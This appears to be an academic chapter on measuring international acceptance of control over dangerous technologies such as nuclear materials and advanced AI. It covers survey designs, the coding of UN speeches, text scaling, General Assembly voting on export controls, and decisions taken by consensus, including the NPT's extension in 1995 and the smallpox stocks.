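| Inspection | Nobody; only countries outside the controlling group; everyone, including the controllers |
| Leaving | Free after a year's notice; allowed, with loss of access; punished with sanctions |

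After choosing between two proposals, respondents would say whether each arrangement would be justified and whether their country should go along with it. Someone who said that an arrangement was unjustified but that their country should go along with it would be acquiescing, which a forced choice can't detect.

Asking both questions would also show what each concession achieves. Suppose guaranteed access raised the share who would go along from 50 to 65 per cent, but the share who thought the arrangement justified only from 40 to 42. The concession would mostly have secured acquiescence. In the compliance model, it would have raised *g* (what a country gains from the arrangement) and left *l* (the weight people give to its being rightful) almost unchanged. If both shares rose by 15 points, fair terms would seem to be part of what makes the controllers' position rightful.

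The inspection feature would help to test Tannenwald's claim that unequal burdens cause resentment. Two of the three versions subject other countries to the same inspections and differ only in whether the controllers are inspected too. If many more people thought American control justified when inspectors also visited American laboratories, the unfairness of one-sided inspections would be a plausible explanation, though respondents might just feel safer with those laboratories under inspection. The right to leave matters because willingness to stay in an arrangement is most informative when leaving carries no penalty, since fear can't then explain it.

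A survey could ask half of its respondents about the United States and the other half about "the country with the most advanced AI." Comparing their answers would show how much of the reaction is to America and how much is to control by a single state, except that many respondents in the second group would guess which country was meant.

Such an experiment would need large samples. If 2,000 people in a country each compared six pairs, they would produce 24,000 evaluations, or 6,000 for each controller. The margin of error on the difference between two controllers would be about 2 points, before allowing for similarities among one person's answers. Testing whether inspecting the controllers raises support for the United States more than for the UN agency means comparing four groups of about 2,000 evaluations, which increases the margin to more than 4 points. The experiment could easily miss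 an effect as small as the 3-point preference for international rules that Lundgren and Tallberg found.

Even a clear result would show what citizens accept, not what their governments accept. A respondent can reject American control without consequences, but a government that did so might lose access to the models, military protection or trade. The government may also know things about its own security, or about private threats, that no survey can describe. Public opinion would show what a government could defend at home. That matters more where voters can remove the government and care about the issue, but few elections have been decided by the question of who controls a dangerous technology.

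Officials could take the same survey, but a foreign ministry may have only a handful of people who work on the subject. If ten of them each compared six pairs, they would produce 120 evaluations, or 30 for each controller. The margin of error on the difference between two controllers would be about 25 points. Even if the officials answered candidly, averaging their views would not reveal the government's position, because one minister can overrule them all.

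## Coding what governments say

Averaging the answers of ten officials can't reveal their government's position, but governments state their positions in public speeches. Researchers *code* these speeches by sorting passages into categories under written rules, then counting the passages in each category. The speaker represents the state, so researchers don't have to decide how to combine the views of a minister and her officials. But governments choose when to speak, and they have reasons for what they say other than believing it.

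### From a speech to a count

Binder and Heupel took governments' statements about the Security Council from the General Assembly's debates on the Council's annual reports. They chose these debates because every UN member may speak and the occasion stays the same, so different years can be compared. They read every third debate from 1991 to 2009, seven in all. Sampling at fixed intervals can mislead when the material follows a cycle (every seventh issue of a daily newspaper falls on the same weekday), but they saw no such cycle in the debates.

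Binder and Heupel marked each evaluative statement as positive or negative on one of twelve indicators, four each for the UN Security Council's legal mandate, procedures and performance. In 2006, for example, Colombia's representative urged the Council to concentrate on threats to international peace and said that "diluting" its agenda with other issues called its legitimacy into question. Binder and Heupel coded this statement by year, state, direction (negative) and indicator ("Article 39", after the article of the UN Charter under which the Council decides what counts as a threat to peace). If Colombia had later praised the Council's transparency, they would have recorded a second, positive statement.

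The researchers counted at most one positive and one negative statement per indicator for each speaker in each debate. They did not trust repetition as a sign of strong feeling, because powerful states may speak for longer, late speakers may have less time, and styles of oratory differ. The count also ignores how severe a criticism is. Zimbabwe once called the Council's unequal design "global apartheid", which under this rule would count no more than a polite request for better briefings.

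The two authors coded the statements themselves and agreed on well over 80 per cent of their decisions. That figure includes chance agreement. Two people who labelled statements at random, each calling 73 per cent of them negative, would agree on the direction about 61 per cent of the time. But they would seldom agree by chance on which of twelve indicators applied, so the coding was probably fairly reliable.

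### What the 73 per cent contains

Of the 1,531 statements, 73 per cent were negative. The positive share rose from 22 per cent in 1991 to 36 per cent in 2003, fell to 19 per cent in 2006 and was 23 per cent in 2009. Of the negative statements, 65 per cent were about procedure, 24 per cent about performance and 11 per cent about the legal mandate.

| What the statement judged | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
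|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal mandate** | | | |
| What the Council treats as a threat to peace | 13 | 29 | 31% |
| How often it invokes its coercive powers | 8 | 22 | 27% |
| Its use of intrusive instruments | 3 | 15 | 17% |
| Whether it takes over other UN bodies' work | 1 | 58 | 2% |
| **Procedure** | | | |
| Who takes part in decisions | 14 | 212 | 6% |
| Transparency | 159 | 229 | 41% |
| Accountability | 73 | 175 | 29% |
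| Dominance by the great powers | 6 | 115 | 5% |
| **Performance** | | | |
| Fulfilling its mandate | 129 | 209 | 38% |
| Treating similar crises alike | 2 | 41 | 5% |
| Restraining the great powers | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Respecting human rights | 0 | 15 | 0% |

The row on great-power dominance, which includes statements about the veto, comes closest to measuring whether states accept a privileged few. Only 5 per cent of the statements in that row were positive, but the row made up only 8 per cent of all statements. Much of the 73 per cent comes from complaints about secrecy or ineffectiveness, which a state could make while accepting that five countries have permanent seats.

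The percentages also depend on the denominator. Binder and Heupel (2021), in *The Politics of Legitimation in International Organizations*, used almost the same data and counted 294 speeches. About 39 per cent of these criticised great-power dominance, the Council's most obvious inequality. So although 95 per cent of statements about great-power dominance were hostile, roughly three in five speeches assessing the Council did not criticise that dominance.

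Binder and Heupel say that an institution has low legitimacy if under a third of the statements about it are positive, and high legitimacy if over two-thirds are. They acknowledge that scholars have no agreed threshold, and took theirs from a study of media coverage that called legitimacy "stable" above two-thirds and "problematic" below one-third. They also cite a survey which found that the European Court of Justice lacked a large bedrock of legitimacy because only 36.4 per cent of respondents supported it. But 36.4 per cent is above one-third, so the Court would not count as having low legitimacy under their rule. Neither would the Council in 2003, although little suggests that its standing that year was fundamentally different from other years.

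A share of statements also isn't comparable to a share of people. A survey records contented respondents as well as angry ones, but governments choose whether to make a statement at all. Comparing institutions in the same forum would be more informative than any fixed threshold. The General Assembly also debates the IAEA's annual report. If 60 per cent of statements about the agency were positive, diplomats' habit of complaining could not explain the Council's 27 per cent.

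### Who speaks

An average of 43 states spoke in each debate, about a quarter of the UN's members. Binder and Heupel grant that states are probably more likely to use the Assembly to criticise the Council than to praise it. They add that a state which consented to the UN Charter may feel no need to say so again, so some of the silence may be tacit consent.

Most members could accept the Council's position and still produce this result if critics were much more likely to speak than supporters. Suppose that 114 of 190 members, or 60 per cent, accept the position and 76 do not. If 12 of the accepting states and 31 of the others speak, only 28 per cent of the 43 speakers accept it. Critics in this example are about four times as likely to speak as supporters, and nobody knows whether the real difference is that large.

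In the later paper, Binder and Heupel reply that nearly every state is represented, because many speakers talk on behalf of the European Union, the African group or the Non-Aligned Movement. This answers the worry that whole regions are missing, but the count is still flawed because they attribute each statement to the state that delivers it. A complaint on behalf of a hundred governments can therefore count the same as a complaint from one. Group statements are also compromises, and a government that is content with the arrangement may let its group's usual complaint go through because objecting would damage its relations with other members.

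These problems recur at meetings on the NPT. Group statements there usually get more time, according to Elbahtimy's *The 2026 NPT Review Conference*. Counting each indicator once removes the effect of repetition, but a longer speech can still touch on more indicators. Attendance also varies. European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* describes smaller delegations than usual at the 2026 conference, with only four ministers delivering opening statements, and calls gradual disengagement understandable for small delegations. If critical statements became rarer, it might be because fewer governments could spare the staff to write them.

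### Speaking for effect

A diplomat may criticise the Council to win a seat on it, please an ally or impress voters at home. Binder and Heupel accept this but argue that even strategic speech shows which reasons the speaker expects the audience to find convincing. A government that complains about secrecy to gain influence, for example, expects other governments to care about secrecy. Undemocratic governments in Binder and Heupel's study were probably speaking strategically when they called for more democratic procedures in the Council. They did so even more than democracies, and Binder and Heupel doubt that commitment to democracy was the reason.

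Their later paper goes further and argues that insincere claims would be futile unless at least part of the audience genuinely believed them. That seems too strong. If Kuran is right about preference falsification, every delegate might privately think the appeal to fairness is empty but wrongly assume that the others mean it. So the speeches are good evidence of what governments think will persuade others, but weaker evidence that anyone is persuaded.

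There is a similar dispute over the phrase "nuclear apartheid", which critics of the NPT use for its division of states into those with a right to nuclear weapons and those without. For *Law as discursive resource*, Hamidi (2019) read the records of the committee that negotiated the treaty in the 1960s. Hamidi argues that states use the phrase more for strategic ends than from a real desire for equality, and that states outside the treaty later used it to justify seeking weapons. The non-nuclear states in the committee also helped to uphold the division they criticised, because speaking as a "non-nuclear" group gave them influence. But a government can find a category useful without thinking it just, so the records don't show that these states accepted the privilege of the five nuclear powers.

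In the 2021 paper, Binder and Heupel asked which states praise or attack the Council. They estimated how the number of positive and negative statements in a speech varies with each of the speaker's characteristics, holding the others constant. The Council's own members praised it most. Permanent members made 85 per cent more positive statements than other states, and elected members, who serve for only two years, made 74 per cent more. Permanent members also made 27 per cent fewer negative statements. A measure of whether states accept control by others should therefore exclude the controllers' own speeches.

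States whose General Assembly votes were further from those of the United States were more critical of the Council, by 29 per cent for each standard deviation of distance. Some apparent criticism of the Council may therefore be criticism of America, much as Turkish answers about AI regulation followed feelings about the country. Economically larger states were also slightly more critical. Binder and Heupel connect this with rising powers that had tried and failed to gain permanent seats, and suggest that their frustration partly explains why the positive share fell between 2003 and 2006. These governments may have resented being excluded from a privileged group without objecting to its existence.

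States that accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice made 13 per cent more negative statements about the Council. Binder and Heupel had treated acceptance as a rough sign that a state is willing to give up some sovereignty, and had expected such states to be less critical. They now think these states want the Council to intervene more often. Canada, for instance, told the Assembly in 2000 that sovereignty could not shield mass abuses. If Binder and Heupel are right, some of the Council's critics want it to use more of its power.

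In the first of the two papers, states targeted by the Council's coercive measures were significantly more critical than others, but being a target had no clear effect in the second, which held other characteristics constant and also counted measures from the preceding three years. Binder and Heupel also suggest that the five nuclear-weapon states may be more likely than others to praise the IAEA, and they quote a favourable Chinese speech from 2006. Testing this conjecture would require coding the other members' speeches too.

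### Criticism and rejection

Colombia's complaint in 2006 counts as negative, but Colombia assumed that the Council has a proper mandate and asked it to keep to that mandate. A state that thought the Council should not exist would not mind if the Council's agenda were diluted. Binder and Heupel note that truly revolutionary talk is rare in these debates, because a state that takes part already accepts the organisation to some degree, or at least acquiesces in it.

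Kentikelenis and Voeten (2020), in *Legitimacy challenges to the liberal world order*, tried to code criticism and rejection separately. They used the UN General Debate, held every September, in which each country's leader or representative can speak for about 15 minutes on any subject. From 8,093 speeches between 1970 and 2018, they extracted passages on the global economic order, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the world trade regime. These institutions don't control a hazardous technology, but poorer states have long seen them as run by a few rich states.

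Their coders used categories adapted from the economist Albert Hirschman. "Exit" covered threats to leave an institution, refusals to join and calls to replace it. "Voice" covered fundamental challenges and calls for reform. "Loyalty" covered endorsements and plain reports of cooperation. In 2010, for example, Antigua complained that the United States had ignored a World Trade Organization ruling in Antigua's favour. The coders recorded this as loyalty, because Antigua was angry with the United States and wanted the organization to be stronger. Binder and Heupel would probably have coded a similar complaint about the Security Council as a negative statement on its performance.

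The coders could not reliably tell a fundamental challenge from a call for reform, so Kentikelenis and Voeten merged the two categories. Agreement on the remaining categories then exceeded 90 per cent, but the merger removed the distinction that matters most for measuring acceptance. Only "exit" still identifies clear rejection, and few leaders threatened it. The rarity of such threats is weak evidence of acceptance, since most countries have no realistic alternative to the IMF or the world trade system.

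Criticism appeared in 2,923 speeches, statements of loyalty in 1,067, and both in 323. The share of critical speeches jumped from 20 per cent in 1973 to over 50 per cent in 1974, when developing countries were campaigning for a new economic order, and reached historic lows in the 2010s. The decline was greatest among low-income countries, where the share fell from 49 per cent in the 1990s to 33 per cent in the 2000s and 12 per cent in the 2010s.

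These countries may have come to benefit more from globalisation, or they may have concluded that complaining was useless. Kentikelenis and Voeten raise both possibilities, but the count can't be used to distinguish between them, because satisfied leaders and leaders who had given up would both talk about something else. The loyal statements are ambiguous too. In 193 speeches, leaders said their country was cooperating with the IMF, but they expressed support for it in only 77. A borrower that reports its cooperation without expressing approval is telling its audience only that it complies.

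Countries also became more critical after the Cold War as they opened to trade and joined more of the core economic organisations. Kentikelenis and Voeten describe this pattern without claiming to prove its cause, but it fits the idea that members complain about an institution because they depend on it. *Global Legitimacy Crises* finds that challenges to an international organisation's legitimacy can strengthen the organisation as well as harm it, depending partly on who makes them.

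To check whether the speeches meant anything, Kentikelenis and Voeten compared what governments said about debt relief in different forums between 1995 and 1999. They found 17 cases in which a leader used a UN speech to call for reform and the same country's finance minister or central banker spoke at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank. In 12 of them, the official repeated or elaborated on the leader's point. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 90 per cent. Officials from low-income countries also often missed the meetings. The transcripts of the IMF's closed board meetings showed similar positions in less emotional language. In 1996, Malaysia's prime minister told the UN that the IMF and World Bank acted as debt collectors for the rich North. His finance minister made much the same case to the two institutions in milder terms and welcomed part of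 their plan.

This suggests that coders should trust a government's position more than its tone. It also makes it unlikely that most leaders said things at the UN that their officials ignored elsewhere, though a government could still be insincere and bargain for the same thing everywhere.

For the NPT, coders could record what each speaker wants to happen, because a simple tally would count three different positions as negative. At a preparatory session for the 2026 review conference, according to a United Nations summary record, the Non-Aligned group expressed deep concern at the nuclear-weapon states' lack of progress on disarmament. It cited Article VI of the treaty and the promises made at conferences in 1995, 2000 and 2010. The group was holding the five states to the treaty's terms, which is compatible with conditional acceptance. A speaker who said that the five never had any right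 to their weapons would be rejecting the exemption, and one who urged members to leave would be rejecting the treaty.

Even then, much of what coders recorded would be routine. Arms Control Association's *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* reports that delegates from 145 states at the 2025 preparatory meeting "dutifully reiterated their support" for the treaty's aims and read out familiar statements. If states say this whether or not they accept the arrangement, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the statement is almost no evidence either way. Comparing each government's statement with its previous one would reveal more, because dropping the usual sentence of support would take a deliberate decision.

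### Letting a computer place the speakers

Reading thousands of speeches is slow, and readers bring their own expectations. Wordfish, a statistical program that political scientists first used on texts such as election manifestos, avoids both problems by counting words. It assumes that governments with different positions use some words at different rates, and it estimates the positions from those rates without anyone telling it what the disagreement is about. If speech *i* uses word *j* an expected *λ* times, the model is

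log *λ* = *α*ᵢ + *ψ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ

Here *α* allows for the length of the speech, *ψ* for how common the word is, *θ* is the speaker's position, and *β* is how strongly the word separates speakers. If "disarmament" had a *β* of 0.5, a speaker at position +1 would use it about 2.7 times as often as one at −1 in a speech of similar length. A word like "treaty", which everybody uses, would have a *β* near zero and be no help in estimating a speaker's position.

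Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, used the program Wordfish to place national statements at NPT review conferences on a scale, which they interpreted as running from an emphasis on non-proliferation to an emphasis on disarmament. They found little evidence of a growing gap between the nuclear-weapon states and the other states. Pessimists had argued that this gap was growing and would cause the treaty to unravel.

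This is evidence against the claim that the two groups are moving apart, but the gap between them may still be wide. Non-nuclear states could also lose patience without much change in their vocabulary, since a program that counts words would score "we expect disarmament" and "we no longer expect disarmament" almost the same. The scale also doesn't run from acceptance of the treaty to rejection of it. The Non-Aligned group talks a great deal about disarmament because it wants the treaty carried out. Two more review conferences have failed to agree on a document since Barnum and Lo published, so their finding may no longer hold.

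Wordfish also places every disagreement on a single scale, and researchers have to decide afterwards what the scale means. *Four years later, member countries are still divided about what the nuclear ban treaty means* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) shows how difficult that can be. It analyses 184 speeches from the 2022, 2023 and 2025 meetings of the TPNW, whose members reject the special position of the nuclear-weapon states. Onderco and Vignoli interpreted one end of the scale as a humanitarian view of disarmament, which they call progressive, and the other as a concern with security, which they call conservative. On average, states moved towards the security end between 2022 and 2025. Several NATO countries had observed the earlier meetings, but none came in 2025. If those countries spoke mainly about security, their absence would have moved the average towards the humanitarian end instead.

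"Russia" separated speakers more than any other word. Onderco and Vignoli take this as a sign that the members are divided over the war in Ukraine. If so, the scale may partly measure speakers' willingness to mention the war rather than their governments' views on banning nuclear weapons. "Survivors" appeared at the same end as "Russia", although one would expect a word for the victims of nuclear explosions at the humanitarian end.

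An earlier article from the same project, *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences*, found that belonging to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, particularly in Latin America or Africa, affects a state's position on the scale. It attributes this to governments in a zone coming to see nuclear weapons in similar ways as they work together. That is plausible, but some of the similarity may be an artefact of the method. In the 2025 analysis, the terms at the humanitarian end included the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the Latin American zone. Latin American governments naturally mention their own treaty, so a program that counts words will place them close together even if their views differ. Repeating the analysis without the names of treaties and countries would show how much of the similarity depends on those names.

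## Reading votes and decisions taken without a vote

A government can stay out of a debate, but when the UN General Assembly votes, most members vote for, vote against or abstain, and the UN publishes the result by country. Unlike speeches, votes therefore cover contented states as well as critics. But each delegation gives a single answer to another government's text, which has many parts.

### China's resolution on peaceful uses

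In 2021, China proposed a resolution on civilian trade in materials, equipment and technology that could also be used to make weapons. *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021) described it as China's first arms-control proposal at the UN in 30 years. The Assembly has adopted four versions, in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026.

The resolution supports the treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also asserts that every state has an "inalienable right" to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and it objects to undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. Its main target is the export-control groups. China wanted to move the discussion to the UN, where importing countries also vote. The first version asked the Secretary-General to collect members' views, including on which restrictions were undue, and report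 back.

Opponents feared that this would discredit the groups. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1* summarizes the 2021 debate in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Switzerland objected that two paragraphs wrongly challenged the legitimacy of export controls. Britain, speaking also for France and the United States, said of a related draft that none of the three weapons treaties gave anyone a right to sensitive technology. Argentina abstained and said that the groups exist because states could not reach such agreements inside the UN.

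Some supporters did not think they were challenging the groups. Singapore voted for the resolution because it considered the text compatible with non-proliferation controls. Ghana wanted to protect the right to nuclear technology but added that peaceful use should not lead to new weapons. A government can therefore vote for the resolution while accepting restriction and wanting better terms.

### What the totals conceal

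The disarmament committee, to which every UN member belongs, votes on each text a few weeks before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Total | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 163 | 48% |
| Assembly, 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 175 | 54% |
| Assembly, 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 182 | 58% |
| Committee, 2021 | 75 | 55 | 43 | 173 | 43% |
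| Committee, 2024 | 102 | 53 | 25 | 180 | 57% |

The UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* with 78 votes in favour in 2021, and adopted the 2024 version with 105. Opposition stayed at 53, while abstentions fell by a net 8 and the number of states taking part rose by a net 19. Most of the 27-vote increase therefore seems to have come from better attendance.

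Support also rose by 27 votes in the committee, but this matches 18 fewer abstentions, 2 fewer votes against and only 7 more states voting. The two comparisons differ because the United Nations put off the 2021 Assembly vote until it had a report on the budget, and held it on 24 December, when many delegates had presumably gone home. Only 163 states voted, ten fewer than in the committee. The committee figures are the better guide, and they show a real decline in abstention.

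Even these are net figures. If ten states had moved from abstaining to voting in favour and ten others had moved the opposite way, the totals would not have changed.

The Assembly adopted the fourth version of the resolution on 3 December 2026, New York time. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026), said it had again passed with many votes in favour, but gave no figures. He took the vote to mean that abusing export controls and building a technological "iron curtain" were unpopular. Whether earlier votes support that interpretation depends on which states changed sides and what the text said when they did.

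### Who moved, and towards what

Several governments explained their votes in 2021. Readers can compare those explanations with the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's report on the 2024 committee vote. In 2024 the committee also voted separately on a paragraph condemning "undue and increasing restrictions on exports".

| State | 2021 vote | Position stated in 2021 | 2024 vote on the export paragraph | 2024 vote on the whole text |
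|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Abstained | China had left out proposals to balance the text | Abstained | For |
| Argentina | Abstained | States could not agree such controls inside the UN | Against | Against |
| Chile | Abstained | Supports the export-control groups | Abstained | Abstained |
| Mexico | Abstained | Progress under the existing groups | Abstained | Abstained |
| Philippines | Abstained | The groups do not unduly restrict trade | Abstained | Abstained |
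| India | Abstained | The text supports development | Against | Abstained |
| Singapore | For | Compatible with non-proliferation controls | Abstained | For |

Of the six abstainers, only Brazil moved to support, and Argentina moved to opposition. Argentina had elected a new president in the meantime, so its vote may reflect a change of government more than a change in how the country sees export controls. Most of the net increase must have come from states that abstained or stayed away in 2021 without explaining why in that debate.

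China also softened the text in some places and hardened it in others. By 2022, the request to identify undue restrictions had become an invitation to identify "gaps and challenges". The UN General Assembly's 2022 version still said that control arrangements should be "open to participation by all States" and should impose no restrictions on peaceful technology that developing countries need. The 2024 version said only that they should be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", and should impose no *undue* restrictions. But its complaint about exports was harsher, and now mentioned unilateral coercive measures that violate international law and attempts to impose them through the control arrangements.

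The 2022 text challenged the suppliers' exclusive position, because a group open to every state would end control by a few. The 2024 text mostly challenged how the suppliers use that position. Support rose as China dropped the more radical demand. Consistent with this, Brazil voted for the softened text but still abstained on the harsh paragraph. The increase is therefore weak evidence that more governments reject export controls.

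The paragraph passed with 87 votes in favour, 15 fewer than the whole resolution received, against 53 opposed and 22 abstentions. Reservations about the wording explain only part of this gap. Five states that voted for the resolution abstained on the paragraph (Brazil, Iran, Myanmar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), and another eleven cast no vote on it. Iran is under heavy sanctions, so it is very unlikely to have abstained because it supports export restrictions. Venezuela co-sponsored the resolution but does not appear in the roll call, so a missing vote does not show that a state was indifferent.

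### Insiders, outsiders and the sponsor

Forty of the 53 opponents in 2024 belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and were defending arrangements they help to run. Their votes show only that suppliers accept control by suppliers. The committee vote looks quite different without the group's 48 participants.

| 2024 committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the Nuclear Suppliers Group | 6 | 40 | 2 |
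| Outside it | 96 | 13 | 23 |

Among the outsiders, 73 per cent voted for the resolution and 10 per cent against. The thirteen that voted against were Israel, four very small European states, five countries hoping to join the European Union and three Pacific island states that have agreements with the United States on defence and funding. All have reasons to vote with the suppliers whatever they think of export controls. Dividing states into suppliers and outsiders is a little crude, because India is outside the nuclear group but belongs to the other export-control groups, which may be why it voted against the export paragraph.

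So most outsiders seem dissatisfied with the terms on which they can buy sensitive technology, or at least willing to say so when it has few consequences for them. It does not follow that they think suppliers have no right to refuse a sale.

The sponsor's identity also affected the result. In late 2024, eleven UN members had diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing. Only Saint Kitts and Nevis voted for China's resolution, while six of the others abstained, two voted against and two did not vote. Nauru, which had switched its recognition to Beijing that January, co-sponsored the resolution. It was not on the 2021 list of co-sponsors in *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Nauru's co-sponsorship probably reflected its new relations with Beijing rather than a change in its views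 on technology exports.

China's conduct in 2021 shows why votes should not be taken at face value. China complained that the United States had been urging others to oppose a Chinese resolution. It then announced that it would vote against a separate text on complying with arms-control agreements, though it said it supported that text's basic elements. The committee approved the text by 166 votes to 3, with only North Korea and Iran joining China. Someone who read the roll call but not the debate would conclude that China opposed keeping such agreements.

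### Placing states on a scale

Combining many votes reduces the influence of any one sponsor or quarrel. An *ideal point* is a state's position on a scale, estimated from its voting record. In the basic model, a state compares a resolution with the status quo and votes for whichever is closer to what it wants.

Suppose the scale measures how strictly suppliers should restrict exports, from 0 for no restrictions to 10 for very tight ones. The status quo is at 8 and a proposed resolution is at 4. The midpoint is 6, so states below 6 vote for the resolution and states above 6 vote against it. States at 1 and 5.9 both vote for it, though the first wants almost no restrictions and the second wants only a modest relaxation.

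Suppose the sponsor softens the resolution to 6. The midpoint moves to 7, so a state at 6.5 switches from opposing the resolution to supporting it, though its preferences are the same. This could explain part of the rise in support for China's text between 2021 and 2024.

Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, developed a widely used version of this method. In simplified form, a state's leaning on a resolution is

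*z* = *βθ* + *ε*

where *θ* is the state's position, *β* is how strongly the resolution divides states along the scale, and *ε* covers everything else, such as a favour owed to the sponsor. The state votes against if *z* is below a lower threshold, for if it is above an upper one, and abstains in between. A computer finds the positions and thresholds that best fit all the votes.

The Assembly votes on different things in different years, so a state's position can appear to change when only the agenda has changed. Bailey and his co-authors deal with this by using resolutions that recur with the same content. If a state changes its vote on an unchanged text, its position has probably changed. China's resolution would be a poor choice because its wording changed every time.

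The resulting scale mainly reflects how far a government sides with the United States and the liberal order it has led. This is useful for many purposes, but it may not predict a government's views on a single technology. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand voted with France and the United States against China's text in 2024, yet all three belong to the TPNW, whose ban on nuclear weapons makes no exception for the French and American arsenals. A single position on a scale cannot show both that they accept export controls run by a few states and that they reject nuclear weapons held by a few.

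The method also fails when states at opposite ends of the scale vote together. On 3 December 2026 the Assembly adopted a Japanese resolution calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reports 148 votes in favour, 23 abstentions and six opponents: China, North Korea, Russia, Iran, South Africa and Israel. South Africa dismantled its own nuclear weapons and has joined the ban treaty, so it probably opposed the text for being too weak. Russia and Israel are unlikely to have opposed it for that reason. On a one-dimensional scale, all states on the same side of the midpoint should vote alike, so the model would have to treat either South Africa's vote or the others' as an error.

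Researchers could build a separate scale from votes on export controls alone, but there are few such votes. Four versions of one resolution, with three possible answers each, can't distinguish many positions, and China's popularity would strongly influence the result.

An ideal point also reflects the government in office, so it can shift when the government changes. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter on the committee's 2025 session, reports that the United States, after its change of president, opposed resolutions it had previously supported or abstained on. The United States also called for votes on texts that members had been adopting by consensus. Everyone had seemed to agree on those texts because nobody had asked for a vote.

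### Aid and abstentions

Aid can also buy votes. In *Does US aid buy UN General Assembly votes?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found strong evidence that American aid made recipients vote with the United States more often. Grants and general support for a government's budget had the clearest effects, which would make sense if governments value money they can spend freely more than a donor's road or clinic. They found no comparable pattern for the other rich democracies in the G7.

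Such a correlation could also arise if the United States gave more aid to governments that already agreed with it. Following the same countries over time reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the election of a friendly government might lead both to more aid and to different votes.

If aid does influence votes, abstentions are especially doubtful evidence of what governments think. A government that privately supports China's resolution but depends on American money can abstain to avoid seriously offending either country. Of the 25 abstainers in the 2024 committee vote, 15 were in Latin America or the Caribbean, where many economies depend heavily on the United States. This is consistent with abstaining under pressure. But Chile and Mexico are in the same region, and their favourable statements in 2021 about the existing controls sound sincere.

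If none of the 25 secretly favoured the resolution, true support was 57 per cent of those voting, and if all of them did, it was 71 per cent. This range assumes that all 102 votes in favour were sincere. Dreher and his co-authors did not study Chinese aid, but if Chinese loans influence votes as American grants seem to, some of the 102 supporters may have cared more about the loans than about export controls.

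Pressure should matter most for votes that a powerful state cares about and a small state doesn't. A government with no nuclear industry loses little by voting on nuclear exports as its creditor wishes. Its vote would be better evidence of its own view if a supplier had recently refused to sell it a reactor.

### Why nobody forced a vote in 1995

When an international meeting decides without a vote, there is no roll call. The record shows only that no delegation was willing to block the decision or insist on a vote.

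The NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 is the most important example. Extension required a majority of all 178 members, or 90 votes. Canada presented a proposal for indefinite extension with more than 100 co-sponsors, so its opponents could see that it had enough support to pass. Eleven non-aligned states, including Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia and Nigeria, wanted a series of 25-year periods instead, which would have given the non-nuclear members a regular opportunity to withhold their agreement. Mexico's own draft tied extension more closely to disarmament.

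The opponents would have lost a vote, and forcing one would only have put their names on public record. The majority also had reasons to avoid a vote. A result of, say, 110 to 60 would have made the treaty permanent while recording that a third of its members objected. The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, found wording that both sides could tolerate. The decision states that a majority exists for indefinite extension and that the treaty therefore continues indefinitely. A government could let this pass without claiming to be part of the majority. Malaysia, Nigeria, several Arab states and others put their reservations on record afterwards.

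The members had also failed to agree whether any vote would be secret. Many non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot, and Western states wanted an open one. A secret ballot would have been the closest equivalent to a list experiment on governments. If 105 states had co-sponsored the proposal and only 95 had voted for it in secret, at least ten would have publicly sponsored something they privately opposed. That would have given researchers a minimum figure for preference falsification. Each side's choice of ballot suggests that it expected secrecy to reduce the vote for indefinite extension.

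The list of co-sponsors is a better measure of acceptance than the consensus because it identifies the governments that openly backed permanent extension, although some had been under pressure to do so. The absence of a vote shows almost nothing about the seventy or so others, because a government that was content with the outcome and one that had given up an hour earlier behaved the same way when the decision was adopted.

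### The smallpox stocks

In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where every member of the World Health Organization has a vote, recommended that the American and Russian laboratories destroy their smallpox stocks by 30 June 1999. As that date approached, it allowed them to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it let research continue without setting a new date for destruction. In 2011 the United States, Russia and several other countries wanted to postpone the question for another five years. Iran led the objections, and the members agreed to postpone it for three. The 2014 meeting also ended without agreement on a destruction date.

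The holders argued that researchers still needed live virus to develop vaccines and drugs in case someone released smallpox or recreated it. Objectors replied that the essential research was finished and that the remaining stocks were a danger. Both sides kept agreeing that the laboratories should eventually destroy the virus.

The objectors may have avoided a vote because they lacked the numbers, but winning one would not have helped them much. The Assembly's recommendations do not bind governments, and the United States and Russia hold the virus. If the two countries had ignored a vote for destruction, they would have exposed the organisation's weakness and might have become less willing to admit its inspectors. They also had some reason to avoid a vote, since even a narrow victory would have shown how many countries wanted the stocks destroyed. Postponing the decision let them keep the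 virus without requiring the objectors to give up the principle that it should be destroyed.

If the members could not agree, the United States and Russia kept the virus. An objector therefore had to build agreement for destruction, which the two countries only had to block. Consensus under these conditions is weaker evidence of acceptance than it would be if the laboratories had to destroy the virus whenever the members failed to renew their permission.

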